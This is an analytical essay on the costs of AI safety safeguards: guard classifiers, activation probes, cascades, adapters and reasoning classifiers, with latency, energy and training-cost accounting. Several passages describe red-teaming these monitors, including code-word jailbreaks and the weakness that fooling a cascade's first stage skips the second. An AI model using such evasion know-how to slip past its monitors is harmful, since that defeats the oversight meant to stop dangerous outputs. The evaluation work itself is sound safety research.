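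Reducing a verifier's compute does not correct its mistakes. In Montgomery and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics from 2025, choosing the solution that the verifier scored highest out of 32 gave 60.8% accuracy, while a simple vote gave 66.6%. Combining the scores with the vote raised accuracy to 69.1%. A safety system cannot do this because it has no vote.

Wachi and colleagues measured how verifier mistakes affect safety by running their filter-and-rank pipeline on 714 harmful prompts, with up to 256 answers drawn for each. A separate classifier judged 9.1% of the returned answers harmful when they drew one answer per prompt, and 13.4% when they drew 256. With a different reward model, the rate fell to 6.8% instead, because that model more often ranked the safe answers higher. Generating 256 answers of up to 512 tokens takes as much as 1,800 TFLOP before any checking. With the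 first reward model, using that extra compute made the system less safe, and it would have done so even if the verifiers had used no compute.

Reducing the verifier's compute helps most when a filter checks a single answer, because the verifier is then the only added compute. If the company's guard reads each request and answer once, the overhead is Q/P, or 12.5%, plus the compute for reading the guard's own instructions. A guard half the size would halve this overhead, and a probe can reduce it to almost nothing because it reuses the chat model's activations.

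## What a safeguard adds when it shares the model's own computation

The company's guard model takes 2 TFLOP to read a 500-token request and its 500-token answer, whatever else the server is doing. Its stand-alone compute, the amount it needs when nothing else is running, is therefore the same as its marginal compute. Using a probe alone would require running the whole chat model to get the activations, which takes 16 TFLOP per request. If the chat model is already answering the request, the probe's marginal compute is almost zero.

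The marginal compute is the right figure for screening live traffic. But if a company wants to search last year's conversations with a new probe and didn't store the activations, it has to recompute them, which takes more compute than running a small guard model. A guard model can also block a request before the chat model starts, while a probe needs the chat model to process the request first, which takes up to 8 TFLOP. A company that uses another firm's model over the internet usually can't see the activations.

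### How a probe reads activations

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Reading d numbers takes 2d FLOPs per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each. A probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 FLOPs per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

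In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such a small classifier is good at detecting requests for help with biological weapons. They trained probes and separate classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that people had used to get harmful answers from one of Anthropic's Claude models. The separate classifiers used between 0.6% and 25% as much compute as the model they guarded.

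A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because a few harmful tokens barely change the average of a long prompt. A better probe scored each token, kept a running average in which the newest score counted for half, and used the highest value of that average. It did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

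They also retrained a copy of the chat model's final layer to classify prompts, reusing all the earlier layers. This classifier did slightly better than a separate one a quarter of the chat model's size. It adds more compute than a probe, partly because the model also has to process a question about harm at the end of each prompt.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that the probe adds 0.1% compute and the retrained layer adds 4.25%, but these figures are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential. The separate classifiers might also have done better with more training. Most importantly, nobody had attacked these probes directly. The test attacks were aimed at other classifiers, and a probe could be easier to fool because it depends on the model under attack.

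### Sending only suspicious requests to a second classifier

A cascade uses a small classifier on every request and a larger one only on those that the first flags. Its average compute per request is:

C₁ + f × C₂

A two-stage cascade adds an average of C₁ + f × C₂ of compute per request, where C₁ and C₂ are the compute of the first and second stages and f is the share of requests that the first stage flags. Suppose the company adds a second classifier as large as its chat model, which takes 16 TFLOP per request. Running it on every request would double the company's compute. If the one-billion-parameter guard screens all requests and flags 5% of them, the cascade adds an average of 2 + 0.05 × 16 = 2.8 TFLOP per request, an overhead of 17.5%. With a probe as the first stage, the overhead falls to about 5%.

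The saving depends on the traffic. If an attack raises the flagged share to 50%, the cascade with the guard adds 10 TFLOP per request. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculated f from harmless requests only, assuming harmful ones are rare.

In their tests, a cascade cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the first stage screened out some of its false alarms. But an attacker who fools the first stage never reaches the second, so results on a fixed set of prompts may overstate the protection.

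### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that these monitors, which use less compute, were meant to improve. Its "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model uses the list to generate example requests and answers to train two classifiers. One classifier reads the request, and the other scores the answer as the chat model writes it and can stop it partway through.

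Classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku cut the success rate of automated attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to under 5%, with a reported overhead of 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which Anthropic describes as not statistically significant.

The paper's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype, not the system with the 23.7% overhead. An estimated 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours red-teaming the prototype, which means trying to break it so that its developers could learn its weaknesses. None found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most dangerous questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and its overhead was probably far above 23.7% because its classifiers were built from the same model they guarded.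 The red-teaming result therefore doesn't show how much protection a safeguard with a 23.7% overhead provides.

The 23.7% overhead is also an estimate from prices, not a measurement of compute. Sharma and colleagues applied Anthropic's public price per token for each model to 1,000 conversations, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The same classifiers would have a different overhead on a service with short questions and long answers.

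The 2026 paper covers four versions of the system, starting with a new implementation of the 2025 design. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got detailed answers to at least six of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Classifier compute (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
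| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two such classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier for flagged exchanges | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Reading the request and answer together helps against attackers who tell the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals. This takes more compute, which the cascades then reduce.

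The cascade formula explains most of the savings. In the third system, the first classifier uses a third as much compute as the second and flags about 10% of traffic. The system therefore uses 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic, and 77% of that goes to the first classifier. Running the second classifier on all traffic would take about 64 on the table's scale. The probe in the final system flags 5.5% of traffic, and 5.5% of 64 is 3.5, the figure in the table.

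This calculation also shows that the cascade produced only part of the improvement. A newer classifier and more efficient software brought the figure down from 150 to about 64. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put this reduction at a factor of three, somewhat more than these rounded figures imply.

The probe also improves the final decision. For flagged exchanges, the system combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the classifier's, weighted 0.45. In tests on stored attacks, the combination did better than either score alone, because their errors tend to differ.

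Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Its vulnerability rate was the lowest of the four systems, but that rate is based on a single discovered vulnerability. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the earlier cascade, red-teamers would still have about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the probe cut compute to an eighth without an obvious loss of protection, but not the claim that it made the system safer. The four systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

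How much refusals fell depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% for the final system. Against the new implementation of the 2025 design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%, the drop is only about a third. The two intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates than the final one.

### Probes for Gemini

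Google DeepMind also uses probes in its public models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with Gemini models instructed to classify the same requests. The overall error in the table is a weighted average that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

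| Classifier | Overall error | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 6.2% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 3.5% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 2.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Redesigned probe, trained on short prompts | 2.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |

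An attention probe learns which tokens to give the most weight. The redesigned probe does this within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window score, so a long stretch of harmless code can't dilute the score of a harmful request.

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the Gemini classifiers, but that comparison leaves out their development. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations for up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. The researchers trained each main design from 100 random starting points. They also had AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, try about 2,500 designs. These fixed costs are probably small per request for a company as large as Google, but they would matter more for a smaller company.

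The redesigned probe missed twice as many of the disguised attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cascade can recover some of the lost accuracy. Kramár and colleagues' cascade uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and sends uncertain cases to Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

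The paper also reports that a cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the simple formula, sending 8% of requests to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. The two figures may come from different thresholds, or the requests sent to Flash may have been shorter than average.

### Adapters that read every layer

A developer can also attach an adapter to the chat model. This small network has more capacity than a linear probe but still reuses the chat model's computation. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tests several adapters. The best classifier among them is a narrow copy of the chat model that runs beside it and reads its activations at every layer.

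The table gives their results for the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Each score is the chance that the classifier rates a random harmful or false example above a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Classifier | Added compute | Harmful requests | Harmful answers | False statements in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate small model | Under 1% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
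| Linear probe | Under 1% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Adapter | Under 1% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate model of the same size | 100% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The full-size classifier was a fine-tuned copy of the chat model, but it still added 100% because fine-tuning had changed its activations and the server could not reuse the original model's. On two other models, Mistral and Gemma, the full-size classifier remained slightly better than the adapter.

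Krishna and colleagues also used adapters to change the answers. One adapter checks whether a request is harmful, and if it is, a second one takes over choosing the words. On Zephyr-7B, a model without safety training, the adapters and ordinary fine-tuning both cut the score on a test of harmful answers from 0.58 to 0.04. Fine-tuning lowered the model's conversation score from 7.07 to 6.37 out of 10, while the adapters lowered it only to 6.89.

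Fine-tuning added no compute per request, and the adapters added less than 2%. Many companies would accept that increase to avoid about three-quarters of the lost conversational quality. The 2% doesn't include the compute used to train the adapters, first on general text and then on safety examples.

### OpenAI's reasoning classifier

OpenAI has accepted a much larger overhead in exchange for flexibility. Its Safety Reasoner is a language model that reads a written policy, reasons about whether a request or answer breaks it, and gives a verdict. OpenAI can change the policy without retraining the model, which lowers fixed costs, but the reasoning uses more compute per request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two open models that work the same way, reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of "total compute" in some recent launches.

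The share reached 16% even though OpenAI uses cascades in some areas. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. OpenAI also often starts a launch with stricter policies and more safety compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks, so the 16% may describe an early period rather than normal operation.

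More compute doesn't guarantee better classification. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the open models acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform the reasoning models, which can be slow and use a lot of compute. In one test, a model had to judge each item correctly under several policies at once. Safety Reasoner succeeded on 52.2% of items and the open models on 46.3% and 43.6%. The extra compute makes most sense for a new risk, when a company has few examples and expects its policy to change. For a stable policy with plenty of examples, a trained classifier may be more accurate and use less compute.

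### Percentages of different totals

Anthropic's 23.7% and OpenAI's 16% have different denominators. Anthropic divides the cost of its classifiers by the cost of running the chat model without them. OpenAI divides safety compute by a total that already includes it. If s is the share of the total and o is the overhead:

o = s ÷ (1 − s) and s = o ÷ (1 + o)

A 16% share of the total is equivalent to an overhead of about 19% on the rest (0.16 ÷ 0.84). A 23.7% overhead is equivalent to about 19% of the total (0.237 ÷ 1.237). The two published figures differ by almost eight percentage points, but the gap is about five points when both are expressed as overheads and about three when both are expressed as shares.

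The percentage also depends on the size of the guarded model. The company's guard adds 12.5% to an eight-billion-parameter chat model, but the same 2 TFLOP would add only 1.4% to a 70-billion-parameter one. Anthropic's newer figure of roughly 1% is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, while the earlier 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a cheaper model, so some of the drop could come from the change of model.

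Most of the drop in compute overhead from the 2025 design to the final system is probably real. The final system uses 3.5% as much compute as the new implementation of the 2025 design, and 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. That estimate assumes that the new implementation also had an overhead of 23.7%, which neither the paper nor Anthropic's announcement confirms. Anthropic also measured the 0.05% refusal rate and the 5.5% flagged share on Claude Sonnet 4.5, not on Opus 4.0, and gives no overhead for Sonnet 4.5.

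The companies' figures also cover different risks. Anthropic's are for classifiers that detect help with weapons, and the 23.7% system covered only chemical weapons. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner works on several kinds of harm and also checks images and videos. Neither company's percentage appears to include training the classifiers or paying people to attack them.

OpenAI doesn't name the launches behind its 16% figure or say whether it includes the small classifiers that run first. It also doesn't define "total compute", which could mean the compute used to serve one product or include training. If half of the total were training, safety reasoning would take 16 of every 50 units used for serving. That would be an overhead of 47% on the other 34 units, compared with 19% if the total were all serving compute.

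## Latency, and the step from operations to money

A FLOP count doesn't directly give the chip-hours a company pays for or the seconds a user waits. The company's eight-billion-parameter model uses 256 TFLOP to write either 32 answers of 500 tokens each or one answer of 16,000 tokens. On a chip similar to an H100, the 32 short answers could be ready in about three seconds, while the long one would take almost a minute and a half.

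### Why writing answers leaves chips underused

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights from memory. At two bytes per parameter, the company's model has 16 gigabytes of weights. A chip that reads three terabytes per second, slightly less than an H100, needs 5.3 milliseconds per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 2.7 seconds.

The arithmetic takes far less time. Each token needs 16 billion FLOPs, and the chip can perform about 900 TFLOP per second. When generating a single answer, the chip uses only about 0.3% of that capacity.

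Servers therefore generate several answers together, which engineers call batching. The chip reads the weights once per step and uses them for every answer in the batch, so eight answers take about as long as one. By this estimate, arithmetic would become the limit on speed at around 300 answers. In practice, memory becomes a problem sooner, because the chip must also store and read the earlier results for each answer.

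Training uses chips much more fully. The text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. If fine-tuning ran at 40% of the chip's top speed, the company's run of 1.26 million TFLOP would take about an hour. The same chip would need almost five days to do the same number of operations if it were writing answers one at a time.

The difference also affects cost. Suppose the chip costs $3 per hour and every answer has 500 tokens. The table shows the cost of generating the answers to one request. It excludes running the guard model and processing the request.

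| Server | One answer per request | Best-of-eight |
|---|---|---|
| Handles one request at a time | 0.22 cents | 0.22 cents |
| Always writes 32 answers at once | 0.007 cents | 0.056 cents |

When a server has spare capacity, the seven extra answers in best-of-eight sampling add almost nothing to the cost. Best-of-eight costs eight times as much as a single answer when the server is full, because the extra answers use capacity that could have served other requests.

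Extra operations can reduce latency. NVIDIA describes multi-token prediction, which uses otherwise idle arithmetic capacity to predict up to three further tokens and check them in parallel.

Checks that must run in sequence add delay. A guard that reads the request delays the first word of the answer. In guided search, the verifier must score the candidates before the model can continue. Best-of-eight adds little generation time, but the server can't show anything until the verifier has scored the finished answers. A user who would have started reading almost immediately has to wait at least 2.7 seconds.

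### Tests with and without a time limit

MLPerf Inference, a set of tests run by MLCommons, measures how fast chips and their software run AI models. In the offline scenario, all requests are available from the start, and the test measures the work completed per second. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random times and the system must answer within set time limits. The interactive scenario has tighter limits. A single-stream scenario, used for video generation, measures how long one request takes.

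MLCommons (2026) sets these limits for two large open models. The limit on time to first token applies to the 99th percentile, so at most 1% of requests may take longer.

| Model and scenario | First token | Each later token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, server | 3.0 seconds | 80 milliseconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B, interactive | 2.0 seconds | 15 milliseconds |
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2.0 seconds | 80 milliseconds |
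| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | 1.5 seconds | 15 milliseconds |

Time limits reduce throughput, the work completed per second, because they restrict batch size. In results from April 2026, a system with 288 NVIDIA chips ran DeepSeek-R1 at 2.49 million tokens per second offline and 1.56 million in the server scenario, where the limits applied. Each token therefore took 1.6 times as much chip time in the server scenario.

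Better software can shrink this penalty. Six months earlier, NVIDIA's server result per chip was half its offline result, at 2,907 tokens per second against 5,842. By April, its best results per chip were 8,064 for server and 9,821 for offline, a gap of 18%, although the two results may come from different companies' machines.

The ranking of two safety methods can reverse between MLPerf's scenarios, although MLPerf itself doesn't test such methods. Suppose a company compares best-of-eight with self-revision, in which the model writes a draft, then a criticism, then a final answer, each 500 tokens long. Self-revision would do better in the offline scenario because it generates three texts instead of eight. But its final answer can't start until the draft and criticism are complete, which takes 5.3 seconds. If users must see the first word within three seconds, self-revision fails, while best-of-eight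 narrowly meets the limit.

A single time limit still shows only one point on the trade-off. MLCommons (2026) introduced another benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, that plots throughput against the speed each user gets. The chart uses steps because a line joining the measured points could suggest performance that nobody has achieved. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, reports that the first round tested up to 16,384 simultaneous requests. Safety researchers could publish the same kind of chart with and without their safeguard.

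### Two measured slowdowns

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) developed AlignBeam for specialist models that have lost their refusals through fine-tuning. A small, safe model helps choose the first few tokens (usually six) of each of three candidate answers. The specialist then finishes all three by itself, and a judge model picks the safest. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of one set of harmful requests rose from 17.5% to 94.4%, while false refusals on a set of harmless ones doubled from 11% to 22%.

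They report that AlignBeam made answers 4.6 to 6.6 times slower on a single chip.

| Model | Seconds without AlignBeam | Seconds with AlignBeam | Slowdown reported | Slowdown calculated from the seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 16.9 | 5.07 | 5.1 |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 2.6 | 13.7 | 4.88 | 5.3 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 2.7 | 17.6 | 6.51 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 5.6 | 25.8 | 6.61 | 4.6 |

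The figures for DeepSeek-Math are inconsistent, and both ends of the stated range may come from that one model. Chawla and colleagues reconstructed the times for the finance model instead of measuring them.

A faster mode generates only one candidate and needs no judge. It takes about twice as long as the unguarded model and keeps about 80% of the safety gain.

Much of the delay seems to come from the software. Finishing the three candidates took about 69% of the time. For Llama, that was 11.7 seconds, or 3.5 times as long as one ordinary answer, which is roughly what one would expect if the software finished them one after another. A server that finished them in parallel could be much faster.

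Choosing the early tokens took another 30%, or about five seconds, for only 15 tokens across the three candidates. This step needed about 0.33 TFLOP if the software stored its earlier results. An ordinary answer of 150 tokens needed 2.4 TFLOP but took less time.

The slower mode may not be needed for safety. In another test, Chawla and colleagues removed the judge and returned the candidate that the combined models rated most probable. Refusals of the same harmful requests rose from 94.4% to 97.9%. But refusals on a mixed set of safe and unsafe requests, which the researchers count as false refusals, rose by 6.4 percentage points. A server that always returned the most probable candidate would not have to finish the other two.

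In their comparison with other defenses, they report that filtering requests with Llama Guard made answers 4.1 to 6.0 times slower. A filter that reads a short request once shouldn't take that long, but they ran Llama Guard in the same three-candidate setup as AlignBeam, so those figures are a poor guide to the delay from an ordinary filter.

Batching changed the result for a different method. *DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's activations as it generates text. A small network predicts how well people would rate the answer, and the software makes 100 small adjustments towards a higher predicted rating. It also removes the parts of each adjustment that would interfere with ordinary requests.

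The timings are for 1,000 prompts on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last two rows of the table show those times divided by the number of batches, which is how long each user waits if no one gets a response until the whole batch finishes.

| | One prompt at a time | Ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model, total | 51.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| DNAlign, total | 123.7 minutes | 12.4 minutes |
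| Unmodified model, wait per batch | 3.1 seconds | 6.3 seconds |
| DNAlign, wait per batch | 7.4 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

DNAlign took 2.4 times as long as the unmodified model with single prompts, but only 18% longer with batches of ten. A company that pays by the hour would care about that improvement, but its users would wait about 7.5 seconds for DNAlign with or without batching. The gap narrowed partly because batching made users of the unmodified model wait longer.

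Batching doesn't explain the whole change, since the time DNAlign added to each batch also fell, from 4.4 seconds to 1.1. Dang and colleagues tested no batches larger than ten. On a server that already uses most of its arithmetic capacity, the gap could widen again.

### Fine-tuning can change the length of answers

Fine-tuning adds no operations per token, but it can make a model write more or fewer tokens. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of fine-tuning reasoning models in *SAFEPATH*. Their own method, SAFEPATH, trains the model to start its reasoning about harmful requests with the words "Let's think about safety first". The other two, which Huang and colleagues also tested, are training on short refusals (Direct Refusal) and training on SafeChain.

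The table gives their results for a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Running times and accuracy are averages over three mathematics and science tests, and a lower harmfulness score is better.

| Fine-tuning | Training time | Running time | Accuracy | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,529 seconds | 65.4% | 49.2 |
| Direct Refusal | 509.5 minutes | 342 seconds | 50.2% | 26.0 |
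| SafeChain | 542.3 minutes | 1,841 seconds | 61.8% | 32.5 |
| SAFEPATH | 4.1 minutes | 1,343 seconds | 64.0% | 10.4 |

Direct Refusal cut the running time by 78% on harmless problems that the model should have worked through. Jeung and colleagues attribute the shorter time to less reasoning, which also explains the lost accuracy. In a comparison of running time alone, this damage would count as a benefit.

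The effect varies between models. On an eight-billion-parameter model, SAFEPATH increased the running time by 6% instead of reducing it, and Direct Refusal saved only 24%. A fourth method, which subtracts the effect of harmful training from the weights, took 4.6 times as long as the original model. This slowdown is as large as some of AlignBeam's, although most cost comparisons would treat the method as adding no computation at inference time. Most of the increase came from one mathematics test, probably because the model wrote much longer answers.

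Inference-time methods can also save time. Jeung and colleagues also tested ZeroThink, which skips the model's reasoning. It reduced the seven-billion-parameter model's running time to 464 seconds and its harmfulness score to zero, but accuracy fell to 47.3%.

The company's estimate of 16 TFLOP per request after fine-tuning assumes that answers stay the same length. If they became 20% longer, which is roughly SafeChain's increase in running time on the smaller model, the estimate would rise to 17.6 TFLOP. This is still far below the 88 TFLOP for best-of-eight, but the extra 1.6 TFLOP would matter in a comparison with a small filter or a probe.

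### Idle machines and supporting hardware

Chips in a real service also spend time waiting for requests, and they need supporting equipment. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the electricity used for a median text prompt in Google's Gemini app, counting it in two ways.

| Watt-hours per prompt | Narrow count | Full count |
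|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | Not counted | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | Not counted | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | Not counted | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The full energy count is 2.4 times the narrow one, a difference of 0.14 watt-hours. Supporting equipment and idle machines account for 0.10 watt-hours of that difference. The other 0.04 arises because the narrow count covers only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centers, to approximate a benchmark run on busy machines.

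Using different counts for a safeguard and the chat model can distort the safeguard's overhead. A guard that adds 12.5% when the company measures both models the same way would appear to add only about 5% if the company used the narrow count for the guard and the full count for the chat model.

Batch size causes similar problems. Elsworth and colleagues note that published measurements of one 70-billion-parameter Llama model range from about 580 to 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour. One of the benchmarks they reviewed runs a single prompt at a time, which probably overstates the energy each prompt would use on a busy server.

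Google keeps spare machines ready so that it can answer quickly when traffic rises or equipment fails. A guard model on its own chips needs this reserve too, but a fine-tuning run doesn't. Idle chips probably make up a larger share of the money spent than of the electricity used, because an idle chip uses less power than a busy one but costs just as much to buy.

Google's full count also includes the supporting models that score and classify prompts, so it should cover any safety classifiers that do this. Elsworth and colleagues don't report these models' share separately, and they exclude training.

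### What a second of delay is worth

How much a delay costs depends on who or what is waiting. The table compares how much Chen and colleagues' added refusal example and AlignBeam's default setting each delay Llama-3.1-8B.

| Use | Added refusal example | AlignBeam |
|---|---|---|
| One chat answer | 0.05 seconds | 13.6 seconds |
| An agent that makes 300 calls in sequence | 15 seconds | 68 minutes |
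| An overnight job of 1,000 prompts, one at a time | 50 seconds | 3.8 hours |

A chat user's waiting time can cost more than the chip time. If a company values its users' time at $20 per hour, AlignBeam's delay costs 7.6 cents per answer, compared with 1.1 cents for the chip at $3 per hour. Delay before the first word should count in full, but slower writing after that matters less because many people read more slowly than the model writes. A fixed limit on delay may work better than a price per second, since users may give up after a certain point. MLPerf's limits of 1.5 to 3 seconds for the first token would be a reasonable starting point.

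Small delays add up when an agent makes many calls in sequence. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025), agents are one reason MLCommons expanded its interactive tests. The company should count the delay along the longest chain of calls that have to wait for each other, because calls that run side by side add little to the total. It could also let some checks run while the agent continues with harmless steps, and make the agent wait only before actions it can't undo, such as sending a payment.

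For overnight work, delay adds no cost unless the job misses its deadline, so the company should compare methods by their throughput at large batch sizes. The price to charge for the chips depends on what the company would otherwise do with them. If they would sit idle until morning, the extra cost is mainly electricity. If the company could use them for training or stop renting them, it should charge the safety method the full hourly price.

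## Spreading the cost of training over its uses

At $3 per hour for a chip, the company's final fine-tuning run costs about $3. But someone also has to write the refusals, find good settings, test the model and pay for the runs that fail. The table adds these costs one at a time, using invented prices.

| Item | Assumption | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | One chip-hour | $3 | $3 |
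| Failed runs | Two | $6 | $9 |
| Search for settings | 50 trials, each a fifth of a full run | $30 | $39 |
| Safety answers | 256, at $5 each to write and check | $1,280 | $1,319 |
| Evaluation | 10 chip-hours and 20 hours of grading at $50 | $1,030 | $2,349 |
| Red-teaming | 100 hours at $60 | $6,000 | $8,349 |
| Staff | One engineer for 80 hours at $100 | $8,000 | $16,349 |

Computation accounts for only $69 of the total. Its share would be much larger for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but the final training run would still be only part of the cost.

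Charging the whole $16,349 to fine-tuning and nothing similar to best-of-eight would be unfair, because best-of-eight also needs an engineer, an evaluation and red-teaming. If those items cost the same for both methods, they don't affect the difference in cost. The remaining $1,319 is what fine-tuning adds, and the company should compare it with what it would spend on training and calibrating a guard model.

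### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covered

A well-known dispute over the boundary of training cost concerns DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of "full training" as $5.576 million, assuming an H800 chip rents for $2 per hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
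| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from general formulas that a model of this design would need about 2.5 million chip-hours. It puts their cost at only $2.9 million, or about $1.16 per hour instead of $2.

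DeepSeek's report states that its reported training cost excludes earlier research and test runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. *How DeepSeek Did It* describes sceptics who said the figure also omitted salaries, buying and labelling data, and failed runs. The newsletter Interconnects also questioned the figure in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, but later clarified that it was mostly objecting to the public's reaction, since DeepSeek had stated the exclusions itself.

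In *DeepSeek Debates*, the chip-industry analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) counted a much wider range of costs. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history, and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. They also noted that a team took several months to develop one of V3's main innovations, a way to use less memory when generating text.

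The server and operating costs add up to more than 450 times DeepSeek's figure, but they aren't the cost of V3 either. Only part of them should be charged to V3, because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two companies used them for trading, research and serving models as well as training. The chips could also train later models.

The two totals are useful for different purposes. A company that already had DeepSeek's recipe and data could use the $5.576 million to estimate the rent for repeating the training. A company that wanted to discover such a recipe would need a budget for research, staff and many more chips. Neither total gives the cost of making V3 safe. The post-training line item comes closest, but that $10,000 is the rent for a stage that also trained the model to reason, and it excludes the research behind that stage.

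DeepSeek later claimed an even lower training cost for its reasoning model R1, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. R1 started from V3, so a company without V3 would have to add V3's $5.576 million. V3's post-training had in turn used reasoning examples from an R1-series model, which makes it hard to separate the two models' costs.

### Settings, evaluation and lost time

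*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, gives a more detailed account of post-training. It criticises the habit of reporting a single dollar figure and gives the elapsed time instead. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Post-training took about nine of those days. At the price of the whole cluster, those days cost roughly $440,000, or 16% of the total cost, compared with 0.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The models and training methods differ, and so do the activities each figure covers. The Olmo figure includes time for choosing settings, evaluating the results and recovering from failures.

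In the first stage of post-training, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. The four runs cost about $74,000, of which the successful one cost about $18,000. Evaluating and merging the results took another 12 hours. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the team lost at least one day out of about five to unstable equipment. A report of only the successful runs would leave out the other three learning-rate runs, the 12 hours of evaluation and merging, and the time lost to unstable equipment.

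The Olmo total covers 56 days, which don't include the team's work developing its methods on models of seven billion parameters or fewer. But the total may be too high because it includes the cost of all 1,024 chips throughout. Pre-training used only half of them for the first nine and a half days, so about $230,000 of the total is for chips that the main run wasn't using.

Developers can reduce the cost of a search without skipping it. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a search that trains only k of a model's L blocks, the repeated groups of layers that do most of its computation. The software runs the other blocks once and stores their outputs for every trial. After the search, it trains the full model once with an adjusted version of the best learning rate. Leaving out the parts of the model outside the blocks, the compute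 for R trials is:

full search: 3LR

reduced search and final run: (L − k) + 3kR + 3L

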